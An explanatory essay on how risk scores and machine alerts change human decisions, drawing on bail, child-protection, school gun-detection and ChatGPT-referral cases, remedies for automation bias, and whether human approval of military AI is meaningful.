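A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to weigh the risk of a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. A risk score should improve the judge's estimate of that risk, but it can also change how much risk the judge will accept.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested for this second effect in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans, with or without a risk score. They compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk, so any remaining difference came from how people weighed the risk.

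In the loan decisions, the score made people more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the pretrial decisions, it made people more sensitive to increases in risk. A simple curve shows what that means:

chance of detention = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(r − t)))

Here r is the perceived risk, t is the risk at which a person is equally likely to detain or release, and b is how sharply they respond to changes in risk. With invented values and t at 50%, the curve gives:

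| Perceived risk | Chance of detention, b = 4 | Chance of detention, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 69% | 83% |

The person with the steeper curve detains more of the defendants who seem dangerous and fewer of those who don't. Whether total detentions rise depends on the number of defendants of each kind. In the experiment, the change increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

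Green and Chen's experiment separates people's estimates of risk from their threshold for acting on it, which studies of real courts can seldom do. However, the participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail.

### Scores in court

Virginia has given judges risk scores for some nonviolent felonies since the early 2000s, partly to find low-risk offenders whom the state could keep out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores. In an earlier version of the study, they reported longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. But they detected no fall in imprisonment and no gain in public safety.

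One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more. Courts have long held that young offenders are less to blame. A judge who agrees may accept the score as a prediction and still not want to act on it, so this override is not algorithm aversion.

Stevenson and Doleac relied on comparisons around the time the state adopted the scores, when other things may also have changed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first to test the effect of such scores on real judges by random assignment. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the trial and introduced their method in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They used the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date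 or commit a new crime, and randomly assigned whether the judge saw it in 1,891 cases. Seeing it made little difference to decisions on average. There was weak evidence of milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

It is difficult to tell whether the score made decisions more accurate, because nobody learns what a defendant who stayed in jail would have done if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use random assignment to get around this. Apart from chance, the cases with and without the score contain the same proportion of defendants who would cause no trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these harmless defendants in one group, the judge must have imposed cash bail on fewer of them. For groups of equal size:

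change in false alarms = harmless defendants released without the score − harmless defendants released with it

Suppose there are 1,000 cases of each kind, and the judge releases 540 harmless defendants without the score and 560 with it. The score prevents 20 false alarms, although nobody can identify which defendants were affected.

By this method, the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, made them less accurate. A bail decision also doesn't always determine whether someone goes free. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a second trial of the same assessment in Utah, notes that a defendant may stay in jail after a judge orders their release, for example because the arrest broke the terms of release in another case.

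A larger study of overrides supports trusting the score over the judge, although the Wisconsin result might suggest the opposite. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in 2023 that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The two studies covered different courts and tools, so neither shows whether judges' overrides in another court improve decisions.

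### Scores in child protection

Workers who answer child-protection hotlines have to decide which reports to investigate. An unnecessary investigation is a serious intrusion on a family, but failing to investigate may leave a child in danger. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in the county's scoring software caused it to display the wrong score for some calls, which created a test of whether workers notice a machine's mistakes.

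*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that hotline workers changed their decisions once they had the tool, but were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In laboratory experiments on identifying targets, many people accepted wrong advice, but they had only a glimpse of a photograph or an aircraft, whereas the hotline workers had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's history.

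This kind of checking can lead to either force or restraint. Child welfare workers spare a family an investigation when they reject a score that is too high, and may start one that protects a child when they reject a score that is too low.

In a trial of a similar tool with 4,681 cases, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomised whether the workers who chose cases for investigation could see the algorithm's score (*Better Together?*, 2025). In early results, workers with the tool became less likely to investigate families it rated as high risk and more likely to investigate those it rated as low risk. Yet hospital admissions related to maltreatment fell. Grimon and Mills estimate that admissions for child injuries fell by 29%.

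The researchers' explanation is that the workers paid closer attention to information that complemented the score. The workers directed investigations toward children at greater risk of harm, whatever the algorithm had predicted. They would look averse to the algorithm on a weight-of-advice measure, because they moved away from its predictions, but the drop in injuries suggests that they used it well. The size of the benefit is less certain, since serious injuries are rare.

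A second trial, in Northampton County, found a shift toward removing children from their families. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports on 4,752 referrals over 14 months, in which some supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. When supervisors saw the scores, children with the highest scores were more likely to enter foster care and to receive services, while little changed for the others. There were also fewer new reports of maltreatment. The extra removals may have protected children, but some of the drop may be automatic because children in foster care no longer live with the families named in earlier reports.

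The two trials are compatible because the officials were making different decisions. Officials in the first trial were choosing which families to investigate. Supervisors in the second were looking for cases that needed closer scrutiny, and a high score is a natural reason to do more. One office can therefore take more children into care when scores are high, while workers in another look harder at families with low scores.

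### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed and searched four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert software, which the school system uses to search security-camera footage for guns, had flagged the bag.

Omnilert's staff review the software's detections before forwarding any to school safety officials, who decide whether to call the police. According to Maryland's inspector general for education, as summarised in *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert discarded 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts, fewer than four of which would require notifying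 the police.

That evening, Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert. The rest of the timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the image and cancel the alert. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
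| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The reviewers made the right decision within two minutes, but the principal had not seen it. The inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, according to the local news outlet The Banner. Doing this on a phone could hide the cancellation message. The principal told investigators they had also tried to reach the safety staff, and had noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

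The message changed as people passed it on. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police. By the time patrol officers set out, an uncertain machine alert about an object, which three people had already rejected, had become a report of a person with a weapon. Petrov also gave his superiors a firm statement that left out his doubts, but he reported that there was no attack.

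The alert had gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The school system says that principals receive these notices only "for awareness". But any recipient could start a police response with a phone call, so a cancellation was effective only if every recipient noticed it. If 12 people each have a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, the chance that at least one will do so is about 22%. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general identified another problem, that the school system loses control of an alert once the police have it.

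The students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from their lawyers, says that the system gave a 90% probability of a gun. That is hard to reconcile with a record in which fewer than one alert in a hundred needed the police, although the two figures measure different things, since a replica gun may justify an alert without justifying a police response. Matthews is cautious about the lawsuit's claim that over 99% of alerts were false positives for the same reason. Still, anyone who reads "90%" should also know how often earlier alerts did not need the police.

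Kenwood is only partly a case of automation bias. The people whose job was to check the alert overruled it despite the high probability. Omnilert's staff and the principal trusted it more, but the principal might have dropped the matter if the cancellation had been easier to see. The principal may also have seen the call as a way to find out more, as the commander in the vehicle example might send a patrol, but for the students the call led to a forceful act. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts from the complaint that one officer thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

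Omnilert also faces a lawsuit in which a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the software was running and failed to detect the gunman's pistol. No court has yet ruled on that claim. If the software missed the pistol because of poor camera placement or lighting, as the lawsuit suggests, making it more sensitive would produce more alerts like Kenwood's but might not detect the next gunman's weapon.

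### The ChatGPT account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI confirmed that its automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether to tell the police, but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. A police spokesman confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police beforehand, according to the German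 broadcaster DW.

OpenAI's letter therefore shows that people reviewed a machine's warning and decided not to refer the case to the police, but not that a referral would have stopped the attack. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*), so outsiders can't judge how alarming her messages were or whether she was already planning an attack in June.

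The word "imminent" in OpenAI's rule is a problem whatever the messages contained. How soon an attack may come is separate from how likely it is, and a rule that requires both would exclude someone who was certain to attack eight months later. Waiting for an attack to become imminent makes sense if the observer can keep watching, but banning the account should have ended OpenAI's ability to watch the user. She opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

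How sure a company should be before it calls the police also depends on how the police will respond. Suppose referring a real attacker avoids an average loss of 1,000, allowing for the chance that the police fail to stop them. If officers make discreet enquiries and a harmless person loses only 1, the company should refer someone once the probability that they are an attacker exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If officers arrive with guns drawn, as they did at Kenwood, and a harmless person loses 20, the threshold rises to about 2%.

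In both cases, reviewers looked at a machine's warning and decided against involving the police. Kenwood's reviewers look sensible and OpenAI's look negligent because the object at Kenwood was a bag of crisps, whereas a massacre followed OpenAI's decision. But if each warning has only a 2% chance of being right, a reviewer who dismisses them all will usually look sensible.

### Blame for overriding a machine

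An official who is wrong after following a machine's advice can point to that advice, while one who is wrong after overriding it leaves a record of having rejected the right answer. If officials expect this difference, the advice can influence their decisions even when it does not change what they believe.

Suppose the commander in the vehicle example expects extra blame, worth a loss of 50, for any mistake that goes against the machine's assessment.

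| Machine's assessment | Extra loss | Commander's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58% |
| Threat | 50 for a miss | 70/170, or 41% |
| No threat | 50 for a false alarm | 120/170, or 71% |

A commander who puts the chance of a threat anywhere between 41% and 71% will now do whatever the machine's assessment implies. To an observer this looks like automation bias, although the commander may not trust the machine at all. This effect favors force when the machine reports a threat and restraint when it reports none, whereas omission bias favors restraint in both cases.

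Blame for following the machine has the opposite effect. If the commander also expects a penalty of 50 for a false alarm that the machine recommended, the threshold after a warning rises back to 55%. The Kenwood lawsuit is a real example of such blame, since it names individual school and police officials as well as Omnilert.

An experiment with medical cases suggests that outsiders blame people differently depending on what a machine advised. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, people judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, people showed no similar preference for doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

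Many policies allow an agency to use an algorithm as long as a person can override it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people are often unable to catch the algorithm's errors, so the policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for those errors.

The best evidence that blame changes real decisions comes from bail hearings. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is public, but the judge can say that the algorithm recommended release.

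Albright infers from the pattern of decisions that judges wanted to avoid blame, but some may have followed the recommendation to save effort. A direct test would vary how much blame officials expect while keeping the machine's advice the same.

Other officials regularly override machines, so fear of blame does not always prevent it. Hotline workers in Allegheny County rejected wrong scores even when they had to ask a supervisor first. Needing approval may discourage overrides because it takes effort, but a supervisor who approves one also shares the blame if it turns out badly. In Virginia, the scores were advisory, and judges who were lenient with young defendants had a reason their profession already accepted. Stevenson and Doleac found that those judges relied on the scores less over time, the opposite of what we would expect if they had grown more afraid to depart from them.

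## Designs and training that change how people use machine warnings

Teaching people to follow a machine less is an improvement only if the machine is wrong often enough. Suppose officers fire after 80% of alarms, and training cuts this to 60%. In the vehicle example, a single alarm indicates a real threat about 15% of the time. Over 100 such alarms, trained officers spare 17 more harmless vehicles and let 3 more attackers through, which reduces losses by 1,190 and adds 150. After two independent alarms, 77% of the vehicles are real threats. Over 100 such vehicles, officers with the same training spare about 5 more harmless vehicles and let about 15 more attackers through, which reduces losses by about 320 and adds 770.

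Many of the remedies researchers have tested work like this training, but fewer help people tell correct warnings from incorrect ones.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Having officers record their own estimate before they see the machine's should reduce the weight they give its advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its answers from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. Those who decided first changed their answers in only 5% of their disagreements with the AI.

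For the findings that radiologists usually agree about, their accuracy was:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw the AI's answer from the start** | 96% | 62% |
| **Decided first** | 94% | 66% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer lowered radiologists' accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong, though with so few radiologists, these differences could easily be chance. At those rates, deciding first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of the time. Deciding first is much more likely to help with an alarm that is wrong 85% of the time.

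The procedure took no extra time, but radiologists who had already committed to a judgement were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A commander who behaved the same way might not send a patrol when it would be most useful.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors used a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they decided before seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better. When the machine is good, requiring people to make their own judgement first can lead to worse decisions.

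### Prompts that force reflection

*Cognitive forcing* means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer the question themselves first.

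| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, yet overall accuracy hardly changed. We can infer from the figures that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people who had to reflect were still much less likely to answer correctly than people who answered the same questions without seeing its suggestions.

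Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they disliked the designs and that those who already tended to reason carefully benefited most. A researcher quoted in the article suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may be more willing to accept the inconvenience.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation so that they had to work out the rest. The participants followed fewer wrong AI suggestions about shortest paths and spelling.

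Higher stakes may not be enough to make people reflect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports three studies in which people with AI advice were less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong. Paying more for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In a crisis, withholding an answer would often mean asking for more information, so an interface might need to make that request as prominent an option as firing or waiting.

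### Ranges, base rates and past errors

A single score doesn't show how often the machine has been wrong or what base rate was used to calculate it. Developers often train a detector on data in which a rare event is far more common than it will be when the detector is used, which can make the score much too high. Suppose half the vehicles in the training data were attackers, and the machine gives an approaching vehicle a score of 67%. Where only 1% of vehicles are attackers, the same evidence implies a probability of about 2%.

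von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested a similar fault in a medical tool. With AI advice, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI had trained on balanced data and the other on too many dengue cases. The skewed version made people worse at judging when to rely on it and reinforced their tendency to neglect base rates. Correcting the machine's base rate may therefore help more than warning its users about the problem.

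Counts can also make a record easier to understand than percentages, so a screen could show the commander that 90 of the last 585 alarms were real. A range is useful because it shows whether the disputed estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acting. But a wide range may encourage delay, as disagreement between analysts did among officials at the National War College.

None of these experiments tested a range. Displays of a machine's confidence have had weak effects. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, telling people the AI's confidence level made no significant difference. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw a probability for every possible answer to a visual puzzle corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read an explanation, but the differences between formats narrowly missed statistical significance.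 On logic questions, the probabilities did not improve accuracy.

Past error rates can also mislead when conditions change. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, point out that models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A sensor's peacetime error rate may be just as poor a guide to its accuracy at the start of a war.

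### Explanations

An explanation should help people judge whether the machine's estimate is sound, but it can make them more confident without making them more accurate. To separate these effects, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* showed 27 people the AI's answer to a visual puzzle, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was about 49% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer and rose after the explanation.

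The same research also found the strongest evidence in favour of explanations. With a written explanation, people corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors on logic questions, compared with 27.5% without one, and accepted more of its right answers. This is probably because readers can check a logical argument step by step, which they can seldom do with a claim about what an enemy intends.

Adding more analysis to AI advice does not reliably improve people's decisions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people are more likely to defer to a machine when its answer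 is harder to check.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that software should help people test their own hypotheses instead of defending one recommendation. For the commander, it might list the evidence for and against an attack, a lost driver and a sensor fault. In Benk and Miller's experiment, recommendations significantly lowered people's criterion. Tools for exploring the evidence did not significantly lower it, but they did not improve accuracy either. Weighing several hypotheses also takes time that a commander may not have.

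### A warning without an instruction

Software can report a danger without recommending a response, which leaves people to decide how much danger justifies acting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public. Participants read summaries of crisis-line calls about men having mental health emergencies and decided whether to send medical help or the police. They knew to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

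Some participants received advice from a model that the researchers had biased against African-American and Muslim men. When the model recommended calling the police, participants followed it, and their decisions became biased too. Among clinicians, the odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, participants' decisions showed no significant bias. Both messages implied the same decision under the instructions participants had been given, so the difference probably came from the wording.

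But the flag also weakened the effect of good advice. When the unbiased model recommended calling the police, the odds that clinicians would do so rose by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.6 when it only raised a flag. Among the public, the flag had no significant effect. The study measured bias and compliance, but not whether the men would have become violent, so it can't show how many real dangers people would have missed.

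An officer who receives only a probability also needs to know their own threshold for acting, which is difficult to work out during an attack. Commanders could agree on the losses and the threshold in advance, then compare the machine's figure with that threshold.

### Practice with a machine that fails

Practice with a machine that is always right can teach people to trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

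*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, another medical review, recommends training simulations that include deliberately wrong advice. Tao's experiment gives this some support, since people who had seen the AI fail once struck far less often in the test crisis. But training that contains only false alarms may teach people to dismiss real warnings.

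A better exercise would also include surprising warnings that turn out to be right and attacks that the machine misses. Instructors could then record how many attackers and how many harmless vehicles each officer fired on, to see whether the officer had become better at telling them apart or merely less willing to fire. Instructors would need to explain that the machine fails more often in the exercise than in service, or officers will overestimate its real error rate.

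Other evidence for training is indirect. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but the study did not test whether their training was the reason. Friedman's two-minute lesson on overconfidence improved officials' estimates only slightly.

### Letting the machine decide the confident cases

If people often overrule an AI when it is right, an organisation could let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send only the uncertain ones to people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calculated that this would have raised accuracy on its visual puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%, because people would have rejected fewer of the AI's right answers. But people would have corrected only 31.2% of the AI's errors instead of 37.5%, because nobody would have reviewed its confident mistakes.

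This rule suits rare threats poorly, because a confident mistake may be the worst kind. Petrov's computer rated the reliability of its false alarm as "highest", so the rule would have left the decision to the machine. There is also no record of nuclear attacks to check a confidence score against.

An enemy can also exploit the rule. In the vehicle example, the sensor gives no warning for 9,415 of 10,000 vehicles, including 10 attackers. If the base stops checking these vehicles, it makes 94% fewer checks. But if the attackers learn to look harmless, and half of them rather than a tenth pass without a warning, 50 get through. The absence of a warning is still correct 99.5% of the time, down from 99.9%, so anyone monitoring that rate might not notice the change.

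Probasco and colleagues add that some uncertainty will remain no matter how much data a machine has. Meteorologists have excellent measurements and understand the physics well, but they can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. An enemy's next move is harder to predict because the enemy may be trying to surprise the forecaster.

### A second model

A second model can catch the first model's error only if it doesn't make the same one. Two models may share errors because they learned from similar data or rely on the same sensor or outdated record. In the vehicle example, a second alarm with unrelated errors raises the chance of a threat from 15% to 77%. If the second model instead confirms 95% of the real threats but also half of the first sensor's false alarms, its agreement raises the chance to only 26%, and the commander should still wait.

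A model may also lose its independence when users give it their own answers. In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers had influenced it. An officer who asks a chatbot to check a judgement may therefore get the same judgement back. To avoid this, the officer can send only the raw evidence, without their own conclusion or the first model's.

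In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that always showing people a second opinion reduced their overreliance on the AI but made them reject more of its good advice. This happened whether the second opinion came from a person or another model. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided this problem.

### Fewer errors or different ones

Most of these experiments counted right and wrong answers, not shootings and missed attacks, so the table below is partly inference. It assumes the machine is warning of a threat.

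| Remedy | Wrongful action | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, forced reflection, or a compulsory second opinion | Falls when the warning is wrong | Rises when the warning is right |
| Correcting the base rate | Falls if the score was too high | Falls if the score was too low |
| An explanation that people can check | Falls | Falls |
| An explanation that people cannot check | May rise | No clear effect |
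| A flag without a recommended action | Falls | Probably rises |
| Practice with false alarms only | Falls | May rise |
| Practice with both kinds of failure | Could fall | Could fall |

Distrust has the opposite effects when the machine reports no threat. A person who is less willing to accept that report will miss fewer attacks but take wrongful action more often.

### Human approval when there are only seconds

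Many armed forces rely on a person's approval as the final safeguard. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that it will become nominal in fast, intense wars. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. They quote a user of Israel's Lavender system who spent 20 seconds on each target and described himself as "a stamp of approval". (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt that such brief reviews were the norm.)

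Time pressure also makes a person's approval less independent of the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts shifted their estimates about halfway toward an AI's, and further when they had to hurry, whether the advice made their estimates better or worse.

Requiring human approval can help because a person may have information the machine lacks, as Petrov did. At Kenwood High School, reviewers rejected a false gun alert within two minutes. The requirement also makes somebody responsible for the decision. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that leaders who see AI as humanlike will be tempted to hand it that responsibility.

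Whether approval reduces losses depends on both the reviewer and the machine. Suppose a hurried reviewer catches 30% of wrong recommendations to fire but also rejects 5% of right ones:

| Wrong recommendations per 100 | Loss avoided by catching errors | Loss added by rejecting right ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 630 | 175 |
| 5 | 105 | 238 |

The reviewer helps with the worse machine but does harm with the better one. An army could test which case applies by secretly adding recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, their approval may still establish who is responsible, but it does almost nothing to protect people from the machine's mistakes.

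Hill and Gerras conclude that systems able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person could be fatal. There, people can exercise more control beforehand by deciding where and when the system may fire and what evidence it needs. The argument is weaker for planned strikes. The Lavender user reported handling dozens of targets a day, but 50 reviews of 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. If his account is accurate, the number of targets alone did not force him to work so quickly.

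### What governments have promised

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in how much of the decision they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia joined neither statement. The 2024 wording is narrower and would allow a machine to produce the warning a president acts on.

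The US defence authorisation act for 2025 also made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This too concerns what happens after the decision more than the information used to make it.

The main commitment on automation bias is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a further declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

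The international statements are political, not legally binding, and none sets a standard for how much time a reviewer must have or how many errors they must catch. A state could therefore keep its promise of human control even if the reviewing officer approved everything. Erskine and Miller also point out that scholars and policymakers have paid much more attention to AI that selects targets during a war than to AI that advises leaders on whether to start one.
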